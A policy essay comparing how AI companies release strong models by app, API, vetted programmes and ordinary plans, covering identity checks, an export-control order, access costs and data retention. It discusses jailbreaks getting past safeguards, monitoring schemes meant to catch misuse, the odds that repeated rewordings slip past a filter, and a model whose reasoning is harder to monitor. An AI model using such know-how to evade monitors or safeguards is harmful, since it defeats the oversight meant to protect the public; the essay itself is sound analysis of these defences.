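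A company could also announce at launch which safeguards the API still lacks, and report when each is ready. OpenAI partly did this in its additions to the GPT-5.5 system card, but only once the API was open. If a company delayed API access to products that have little potential for misuse but face strong competitors, that would suggest its reasons were commercial rather than about safety.

A company's reasons for releasing in its app first don't show whether that order reduces harm. To help show this, OpenAI could publish how much serious misuse it found in the app before the API opened, what it changed as a result, and how much it found on each channel afterwards. If the weeks in the app led to no changes, releasing there first would have done little for safety except delay any misuse through the API.

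## The case for admitting users by identity and purpose

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems, and a tester may send an AI model the same request as a thief. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a sample prompt for a macOS program that bypasses the computer's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. A tester could use this program to show a client what an intruder would get from one stolen laptop, and a thief could use it to get into a stranger's accounts. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish between them, and knowing whether the request came from an app or an API doesn't help.

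People who favour vetting think the channel matters less than who the user is and what the work is for. They would let a company offer the same capability in an app and on an API, provided it had checked the customer first. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise proposes limiting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and particular uses, alongside monitoring and safety training.

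### Two designs for restricted access

Ryan Greenblatt described a detailed scheme for biology in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. Greenblatt assumed that people would keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. An AI company would therefore leave biology, particularly virology and synthetic biology, out of its general model's training data, so that someone who jailbroke the model would get little help with a bioweapon.

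The company would then train a second version on the missing data and offer it separately, through an API "or chat service or whatever". To use it, customers would have to submit something like a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price, which would discourage unnecessary use and help pay for monitoring. Several AI monitors would look for signs of bioterrorism, and human experts would read the most suspicious queries. If they found evidence of a plot, the company would permanently ban the user and refer the case to the FBI.

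The monitors wouldn't have to be very reliable, because Greenblatt expected a bioweapon project to need hundreds of queries or more. Suppose the company can afford to have experts read one query in a thousand, and that this catches any given dangerous query only 5 per cent of the time. The chance of catching someone who sends 100 of them is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^100 ≈ 99.4%

The calculation treats each query as a separate chance of detection. It doesn't hold if the attacker finds a wording that gets past all the monitors every time, which Greenblatt acknowledged as the main way the scheme could fail.

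It also shows why identity matters. If banned users could open new accounts, an attacker would lose about five accounts while making 100 queries, which is an inconvenience at most. With a passport check, the first ban could end the attempt. Even then, if 200 people tried, about one would probably finish undetected. Greenblatt proposed shutting down the service or tightening the monitoring if more than three FBI investigations were open at once.

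Greenblatt didn't think a separate service would work for cybercrime, since the main model could probably help with hacking anyway. But the harm from cybercrime depends more on volume, so a company might keep damages below $100 million even if it missed tens of thousands of criminal queries. It could monitor everyone and start requiring identification if the estimated damage became too high.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) proposed tiered access to AI systems in general. The first tier is for learning, and people may use its deliberately limited systems anonymously. The second tier, for research and development, requires more identification and monitoring as the systems become more capable. The third tier contains the most powerful systems. Only vetted organisations with a suitable purpose can use it, and the operator logs what those organisations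 do.

A regulator or independent evaluator would give each system a score from 1 to 3 on four measures and assign it to the highest tier that any of them indicates:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

C is the system's capability, A is its autonomy, D is how serious the consequences could be in its field, and S covers its intended use and safety record. Suppose a company offers a tutoring agent to schools. Its purpose would put it in tier 1, but if it can act for long periods without supervision, it goes into tier 3, because a harmless purpose can't lower the tier.

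Toh and Jain also define the broadest permissible access as the widest access that keeps expected harm below a limit set by the regulator. They don't say how to measure expected harm, so the formula can't determine which tier a real model belongs in. If applied strictly, though, the tiers would probably take GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 away from ordinary subscribers. Anthropic has found a way to vet people for a model's dangerous uses without vetting every user.

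### One model in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group of organisations under Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic admitted over 40 other organisations. By June the participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

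On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, block dangerous cybersecurity work and pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public and gave Mythos to a small number of Glasswing partners.

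The public loses little by this outside the restricted fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos costs the same as Fable, so Anthropic relies on vetting rather than the surcharge Greenblatt proposed to keep attackers away from Mythos.

However, Greenblatt's general model would know little about biology, whereas Fable has all of Mythos's abilities behind its classifiers. Someone with a good enough jailbreak could get from Fable what Anthropic gives only to vetted Mythos users.

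OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme relaxes safeguards in two steps. At the lower level, Daybreak Blue, OpenAI blocks less security work on some of its general models. Customers with Daybreak Red can also use models trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI compared the levels on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available with Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

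Blue made almost no difference here because Sol itself is trained to refuse such requests, even when no outside filter blocks them. OpenAI chose the test to show what Red adds, so Blue may still be useful for ordinary defence. An earlier specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3 per cent, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

### How people get access

Anthropic at first selected organisations for Mythos itself, but security professionals can now apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels:

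| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Applicants | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Where they can use it | Paid plans and the API | Enterprise plans and the API | Enterprise plans and the API |
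| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants go through Anthropic's usual identity or business check and describe their security work. Organisations also declare that they have certain protections, which for Defense Access include a second login step and replacing API keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of the applicant's work, such as professional accreditation or, in some cases, a recent test report.

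Mythos isn't normally included in any subscription, but an individual with Defense Access can use it on a personal plan. The usage rules are the same as for Fable, and on Max and Ultra both models draw on the same allowance. A freelance researcher with Defense Access and a $100 subscription can therefore use a model that a large company can't use until it has passed the checks.

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company later added levels for people willing to prove they worked in cyber defence. It launched Blue and Red on 10 August. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that the launch came days after OpenAI delayed its Astra model because tests showed critical hacking abilities.

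Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key, a small device they need with them to log in. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check for organisations, followed by a review of their suitability. Red needs separate approval, and so does GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity. By default, API customers can use GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses.

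Approved customers can use Daybreak in ChatGPT and Codex, through the API or on Amazon Bedrock. It is off until an administrator turns it on for particular staff or projects. Of the two access levels, only Red includes reduced safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, so a researcher working alone generally can't get them for that model.

### Checking the purpose

It is much harder to check what someone plans to do than to check their identity with a passport, so both companies limit what an approval covers. Daybreak customers may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they can't resell their access. Anthropic's cybersecurity approval leaves the biology safeguards in place. Life scientists apply separately through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic worked with the US government to set up because Fable was blocking professional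 biology and drug development.

A company can also restrict what a model is used for by never letting the user prompt it. Claude Security, a tool for Anthropic's Enterprise customers, runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The user can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. Anthropic has also begun accepting applications from security firms that want to use Mythos in the same way for their own clients. Blocking prompts is a stronger safeguard than a promise about how the customer will behave, although a list of unrepaired flaws could still help an attacker.

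Anthropic and OpenAI can both take access away. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an API customer exceeds the limit on approved users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit. At OpenAI, an individual can lose approval by turning off the required account security or removing the last qualifying key. OpenAI says that fixing the account doesn't restore access automatically. The user has to verify again, and OpenAI may refuse.

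On the API, OpenAI can also suspend a suspicious end user or, if the customer sends no user identifiers, the whole organisation. OpenAI suspends a single user after warnings and a human review, and customers can appeal to get access back early.

### The June 2026 export-control order

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government required Anthropic to tell its users apart by nationality. The government had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026), which cited a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

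Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. It asked Amazon to withdraw them for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to how it had done so. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and Anthropic wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop essentially all new releases.

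The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated API access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to.

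On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. General access to Fable returned on 1 July through Anthropic's own apps and API, and a little later through the cloud platforms.

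A subscription company could comply with such an order fairly easily if it had prepared. Each account normally belongs to one person, so the company could record that person's nationality once and look it up with each request. But Anthropic asked only some subscribers for ID, and it says it also accepts driving licences, which don't usually prove citizenship. So even a subscriber who had passed the ID check might have been unable to show that the order didn't apply to them.

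An API makes the problem harder because the company knows which organisation owns a key, but the order applied to the people using the model. A firm selling a contract-checking service would have had to establish the nationality of its own staff and, on a broad reading of the order, of every customer who sent it a contract. If the firm reached the model through a gateway, the information would have had to pass through another company as well. The hashed identifiers that OpenAI recommends wouldn't help, since they don't record nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality.

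Selling Fable only through an API would therefore not have kept it available. Having a short list of known organisations did help with Mythos, because Lutnick could exempt them and their foreign staff without anyone checking each employee's passport. As a result, Mythos came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. But the vetted organisations had still lost access for two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing partners abroad.

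Nationality was also a poor guide to danger. A Canadian hospital's security team lost access because of the order, while an American criminal would have kept it if Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones. Knowing more about users improves safety only if the company or government acts on facts relevant to the risk.

### Objections to vetting

Identity checks require people to give up sensitive information. According to Gadget Review, Persona, which runs the checks for Anthropic, may turn a selfie into a template of the person's facial geometry, which counts as biometric data. Techzine suggested that this could put people off using Claude. Gizmodo described a wider fear that governments would press AI companies to demand identification before letting people use important online tools, and the June order makes that fear easier to understand.

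Anthropic replies that Persona holds the documents and images, and that neither company uses them for marketing or to train AI models. But Anthropic will disclose verification data when the law requires it, so these promises don't address the worry about governments. Checking only the people who want restricted capabilities helps more. Anthropic says programmers don't need its cybersecurity programme to review their code or fix known flaws, so most of them don't have to apply.

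Vetting is also harder for small teams. In *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model*, technology blogger George Liu described having to enrol because OpenAI's models kept blocking security work, and then having to set up a physical key. That burden is modest, but the requirements for offensive work are heavier. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if its business registration is at least a year old, it has two testers with offensive security certificates, and it can show recent work for clients.

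Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days, and it has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. These measures help small defenders but do little for an independent penetration tester, who needs offensive capabilities that neither company normally gives to individuals. An organisation could employ the tester or sponsor the work, but access would then depend on having the right employer or sponsor as well as the right skills.

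Another objection is that AI companies are choosing winners in the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and could benefit from getting the model before their competitors. Most of the other launch partners were also large American companies.

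Anthropic has since widened the programme to more than fifteen countries. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Still, Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusal that could count against foreign applicants, including the risk that their governments might force them to hand over access.

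Toh and Jain would let public bodies set the tiers, with national institutes coordinating across borders. This would reduce the companies' power, but a government can favour its own country. All the organisations that regained access to Mythos after the June exemption were American. Toh and Jain accept that restricting the strongest models concentrates their benefits, and propose broad access to less capable systems as partial compensation.

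Finally, an approved customer may misuse the access or lose control of it. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks aren't expected to prevent all misuse. Physical keys make it much harder to steal an account with a fake login page. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer let even Defense customers use long-lived API keys, which someone could copy and use elsewhere. Neither measure stops an employee with legitimate access from attacking someone, so the companies depend on monitoring for that. Anthropic requires customers in its programme to let it keep their data for monitoring, with exceptions for some organisations.

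The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI removed Blue access from some individual accounts after finding a fault in its own verification process, and told the owners to reapply. Anthropic checks many of the security controls only by asking organisations to declare that they have them. Mistakes matter more at the higher levels, because an attacker with a Red account can get help with most of the advanced requests that OpenAI's models refuse from ordinary users.

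## The case for wide access on ordinary plans

A vetting programme helps only the people who apply and pass. A translator or a chemistry teacher has no security accreditation and no reason to join a scheme for cyber defenders. If a company gives its strongest model to vetted partners first, these people have to wait, and if it then charges a lot for the model, many of them will never use it.

Supporters of wide access want the strongest models to reach ordinary subscribers at launch or soon after. They would deal with misuse mainly through safeguards on the model. Most could accept vetting for a few offensive abilities, such as writing working exploits. They object to keeping a whole general-purpose model from the public just because a small part of what it can do is dangerous.

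### Learning by trying

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies how people use AI, objected in June 2026 to taking Claude Fable 5 off subscriptions. He argued that people learn what a model can do by experimenting, which is easier when another try costs nothing extra. A bookkeeper on a metered plan, for example, may have to pay for several jobs the model does badly before finding one it does well.

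How much this matters depends on the size of the job. A short question costs 5 or 6 cents at Fable 5.2's API prices, so asking it thirty different ways costs less than $2. Few people would give up over that. But suppose an agent reads two million tokens and produces 200,000. That job costs $24 before any discount for cached input, and five attempts cost $120, more than a month of Anthropic's Max plan. Newcomers are also least able to predict how a long job will turn out, so the argument is much stronger for agents than for chat. (A flat fee doesn't make experiments unlimited either, since each one uses up some of the allowance.)

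Public experiments also let people check what a company says about its model. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Most users couldn't test this for themselves that day because they didn't have access to the model.

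### Defenders and researchers outside the programmes

Small organisations also have software to defend. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may face attackers who use a strong model from another company or one they have downloaded. If the volunteer can't use a model of similar strength, the attackers may find the flaws first.

OpenAI made a version of this argument in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), complaining that restricted access keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. It described Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, as better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. If that balance holds outside the tests, a wide release should help defenders more than attackers.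 However, OpenAI also wanted to sell the model. The balance may also be different for stronger models.

A selected group can do some of this work for everybody. On 19 August 2026, the security company Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon to find flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Google released Argon generally almost two months later, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Anyone who installs the fixes benefits from Wiz's early access. But Wiz is not going to check the booking system that a small hotel commissioned from a local programmer, so somebody close to software like that needs access to the model.

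Safety researchers outside the companies have a similar problem. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get a suitable model, especially those studying behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems. Others could run their experiments but couldn't explain the results, because they knew too little about how the company had built or trained the model.

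An ordinary subscription would solve only part of this. Bucknall and Trager found that many evaluations required only the ability to send prompts and collect the answers, but researchers usually have to do this automatically and many times. A chat window is poorly suited to that, and OpenAI's Pro terms forbid automatic data extraction. These researchers would gain more from early access to the API than to ChatGPT. Those who study a model's internal workings need more, including the ability to inspect and change its internal calculations, which no ordinary plan offers.

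### Who had to wait in 2026

OpenAI and Google staged three important launches between June and October:

| Model | First users | Ordinary customers | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June: about 20 companies | Release planned "in the coming weeks" | Request from the US government |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September: selected organisations | Paid ChatGPT plans: announced on 4 September, US time | Critical cybersecurity abilities |
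| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October: selected cyber defenders | AI Ultra subscribers, paying developers and businesses: 10 November | Feedback and work on safeguards |

The GPT-5.6 preview began two weeks after the export-control order against Anthropic. OpenAI offered the models only to its partners, through the API and Codex, so the public could not use them through either channel. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies taking part. OpenAI said, more mildly, that it had shared their participation with the government. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for seeing powerful models up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own restriction as voluntary too.

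OpenAI nevertheless said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It had accepted the preview because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. It also wanted to learn whether its safeguards would block or delay legitimate work. Twenty companies could report on their own work but could say little about the problems a student or freelance programmer would have. OpenAI had chosen these companies because it trusted them, so their ordinary use was a weak test of whether the safeguards would stop an attacker.

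GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Under some conditions, it could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). OpenAI had delayed the launch several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. On 3 September it gave access to selected organisations in its Daybreak programme and told everyone else to expect access within days.

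Subscribers were angry, especially those on Pro, who were used to getting new models first. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within hours for a messy launch. He hoped that people could use Astra by the weekend but wouldn't promise it. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reported that paying subscribers would get a reset of their usage limits for each day they went without the model. Safety advocates complained instead that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of other models, as OpenAI had admitted.

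*奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Altman had announced access in Work and Codex for all paid plans by the morning of 5 September in China, which was still the evening of the 4th in the United States. The wait that caused so much anger had lasted little more than a day. If the staged launch made Astra safer, most of the benefit probably came from the weeks of work beforehand, when nobody outside the company could complain about being left out.

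Ordinary customers waited longer for Gemini 4 Carbon. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google said it would release the model broadly "as soon as possible", after gathering feedback and working on the safeguards. Google also referred to the US government's voluntary testing of new models. Subscribers to AI Ultra, at $100 a month or more, got Carbon after 13 days. Keverenge noted that Google gave no date for the cheaper plans. By December, AI Pro subscribers could use it too, but only in Search.

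Google planned to widen access to Carbon first through its Fairwind programme, which has more than 650 partners. According to KIberblick, the programme is meant for governments and national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies, and large technology platforms. Applicants go through a background check, and only their internal security teams may use the model. They also have to log its use and protect their accounts with phishing-resistant logins. These conditions are sensible for a model that can find flaws, but a two-person security consultancy or a volunteer project doesn't obviously belong in any of the groups KIberblick lists.

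The 13 days probably made little difference to most people. Carbon scored 59 points on an independent index of general ability and GPT-6 Astra scored 57, according to The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings* (2026), and anyone with a ChatGPT Plus subscription could already use Astra in Work and Codex. The 13 days probably made little difference to attackers either, although a general score is a poor guide to how much help with hacking a model will give once its safeguards are on. Staged launches would exclude the public and slow attackers much more if all the leading companies held back their best models at the same time. The June order came closer to that than anything Google did in October, because it took away Fable 5 just before OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6.

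### On sale but out of reach

Releasing a model doesn't ensure that people can use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish making a model available from making it accessible. They look at what a user has to pay for or own (resourcing), how much technical skill the model requires (usability), and whether it suits the user's needs, including their language (utility).

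Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download, but running it on one's own machines took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips. At about $25,000 each, eight chips cost about $200,000. GPT-4 was a closed model, yet a student could send it a question through the API for a few cents. The open model was therefore harder for the student to use, unless they paid another company to run it.

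At US prices in December 2026, a year of Anthropic's Max plan costs $1,200, which is 2 per cent of an income of $60,000 and 20 per cent of an income of $6,000. A year of ChatGPT Plus costs $240, or 0.4 and 4 per cent of those incomes. Someone on the lower income might just be able to afford Plus, but probably not the plans with enough allowance for long jobs. The free plans don't include Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon.

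Higher token prices affect institutions with fixed budgets in much the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens when OpenAI announced it in June. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50 in September. A university group with $3,000 to spend on output could buy 100 million tokens from Sol but only 60 million from Astra. A large company can pay the difference, or use the better model only where it matters. Solaiman and colleagues also point out that computing resources are already concentrated in industry, so universities often can't run a large open model instead.

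Access also depends on where a customer is. *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), from The AI Downside, a blog that collects complaints about AI, reported that OpenAI launched Astra with options to process data globally or in the US, but not in the European Union. A European firm that has to keep its data inside the EU therefore couldn't use the model at any price. The blog described the gap as only an annoyance for individuals, so its conclusion that Astra hadn't reached Europe at all goes too far.

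Supporters of wide access fear that these differences will compound. A bank that gets a model early can repair its systems, train its staff and work out which jobs to hand over to the model before its smaller competitors have tried it. A delay of a day or two can hardly have that effect, but a price that excludes someone from every new model might, and so might a programme that always admits the same large organisations first.

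### Cheaper models, credits and research access

The simplest way for companies to reduce the cost barrier is to sell a smaller model alongside the strongest one. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 and $6 per million tokens, a fifth of Sol's price. Luna may well be enough for summarising letters or checking a spreadsheet. It doesn't help a researcher studying how the strongest model behaves, or a defender who needs to find flaws that only the strongest model finds.

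Free credits give people access to the strongest model, but who benefits depends on the conditions. In October, OpenAI began offering $500 a month in API credits to eligible Pro and Business subscribers, who are already paying. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, that buys 12.5 million output tokens, which would cover a fair amount of research at a university with no other budget for it. Anthropic's $35 million in credits for securing open-source software is better targeted, since the organisations doing that work often have little money. Solaiman and colleagues note that credits can help researchers with few resources, but that malicious users can also exploit the credits. A company that wants to give away a lot of usage therefore has to check who is asking, which brings back some of the burden of vetting.

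Bucknall and Trager proposed a more ambitious remedy for researchers, a "research API". A company would tell researchers which model they were using, how large it was and what data it was trained on. Researchers could see the probability the model gave to each possible next token, train it further, and compare related models of different sizes. The company would also keep old versions running, which matters a good deal because new models now come out so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a group that needed three months for its experiments could see its model replaced before it finished.

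Under the proposal, only sufficiently trusted researchers with relevant projects would get the extra features. Security would have to be strong, because the features would also help someone trying to copy the model or remove its safeguards. Critics of vetting could probably accept this restriction, since few people need the features.

### Safeguards on the model instead of checks on the customer

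Opponents of wide access reply that a company can't give everyone a dangerous ability and also ensure that it's used only for good. Suppose that one subscriber in 100,000 wants to cause serious harm. A company with a million subscribers then has about ten such people, while a programme with a thousand randomly chosen members would most likely have none, even before any vetting. Easy-to-use apps add to the problem because, as Solaiman and colleagues observe, a good interface helps people without technical skills, some of whom are malicious.

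Giving defenders access to the same models doesn't fully answer the worry about misuse. When a model finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers can repair it, which makes the flaw much less useful to attackers. But many users take months to install repairs, and an attacker needs only one who hasn't. In biology there may be no such defence, because if a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, giving the same model to a million honest people doesn't produce a vaccine in time.

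Supporters of wide access answer that a company can release a model without releasing every ability. The company attaches safeguards to the model that apply to all users, so nobody has to prove anything to get help with a contract or a physics problem. Anthropic's public Fable and restricted Mythos follow this pattern. OpenAI described several layers of safeguards for GPT-5.6. It trained the models to refuse prohibited requests and used classifiers to check their output as they produced it. If a classifier suspected a serious violation, the system could pause the answer while a larger model read the conversation, then withhold the answer if necessary.

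OpenAI also ran automated searches for jailbreaks that work across many requests. The searches took more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. This effort shows that the company took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how many jailbreaks remained. OpenAI said that no single safeguard is enough against a determined attacker, and that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

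Some of OpenAI's safeguards still depend on who the customer is. It reviews accounts that its systems flag, looking across conversations for persistent misuse, and it gives some users access to more sensitive abilities than others. Both sides of the debate can accept a guarded model for the public and a less guarded one for vetted users, but they disagree about how far to trust the safeguards. A jailbreak that defeats them works for everyone with a subscription, so the company has to fix the gap before the method spreads. A fix after a few days may still prevent most of the damage from hacking, but a company can't take back instructions for a pathogen once someone has copied them.

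## What the provider can see on each channel

An AI company can fix a gap in its safeguards only after it notices someone exploiting it. The company can sometimes detect this from a single request, but it often has to compare many requests, which it can do only if it has kept them. How much it keeps depends on how the customer bought access, and businesses can get retention terms that are not available to subscribers.

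Most of the debate is about zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms ask for it because they must control who holds their clients' information. It would be just as useful to an attacker who wanted to leave no record.

### What the companies keep

The table draws mainly on OpenAI's guide to API data and on Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which covers Claude Fable and Mythos.

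| Route | Stored content | Usual period | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT consumer plans | Chats in the account's history | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Automated systems, and staff in serious cases |
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days | Automated systems and staff |
| OpenAI API with ZDR | No prompts or answers | None | Automated systems, while they handle the request |
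| Claude Fable on Anthropic's API | Prompts and answers | 30 days | Automated systems, and a few approved reviewers |
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Prompts and answers, stored with the cloud company | 30 days | Same rules as on Anthropic's API |

All these retention periods have exceptions. OpenAI can keep data longer for legal reasons or to monitor abuse, according to an automated summary of its privacy policy on Terms.Law. Anthropic can keep conversations that its safety systems have flagged.

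By default, no Anthropic employee can open the conversations the company keeps under its rule for Fable. To read them, a reviewer has to go through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log the reviewer can't alter. In September 2025 OpenAI said it was developing features to keep data private even from its own employees. It planned exceptions for automated monitoring and for human review of the most serious risks, such as threats to someone's life or a massive cyberattack.

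API customers can ask OpenAI for one of two arrangements that keep their content out of its abuse logs, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Modified Abuse Monitoring still lets the customer use features that store data. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also stops OpenAI's main interfaces from saving answers for later use. Batch jobs, fine-tuning and the new Agents API don't qualify for ZDR, so a customer who uses them still leaves data on OpenAI's servers. Under every contract, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them.

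ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro users can't get ZDR, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. So a person who pays $20 a month can be more visible to OpenAI than one of its largest customers. OpenAI can review weeks of a subscriber's questions, whereas a ZDR customer on the highest API tier could send up to 21.6 million requests to an Astra model in a day, and OpenAI would have none of their text the next morning. OpenAI does know more about who the ZDR customer is, since it had to approve the contract, but that customer is an organisation that may have thousands of employees or millions of users.

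Requirements about where data is stored lead more businesses to adopt these terms. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data in Canada or Japan must have ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. For storage in Europe, it can instead choose one of two newer arrangements, under which OpenAI keeps some content.

On a cloud platform, the company that looks for misuse may not be the one that made the model. An older version of Microsoft's documentation for the Azure OpenAI Service says that Microsoft's systems and staff analyse prompts and answers for harmful content and patterns of abuse. An answer on Microsoft's support forum says that ZDR on Azure keeps content out of both the abuse logs and human review. It also warns that customers' own software may still log everything, so an investigator might find the text there after the provider has discarded it.

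Amazon customers can buy Claude through Bedrock, where the retained data stays with Amazon, or through Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service where Anthropic handles the data as it does for its own API. Someone who did part of a job on Bedrock, part on Google Cloud and part on a Claude subscription would therefore leave records with three companies. None of them could see the whole job unless they shared data or warnings.

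### Why one request at a time is not enough

Suppose that a safeguard blocks a request for working ransomware, but each rewording has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 300 rewordings succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 95%

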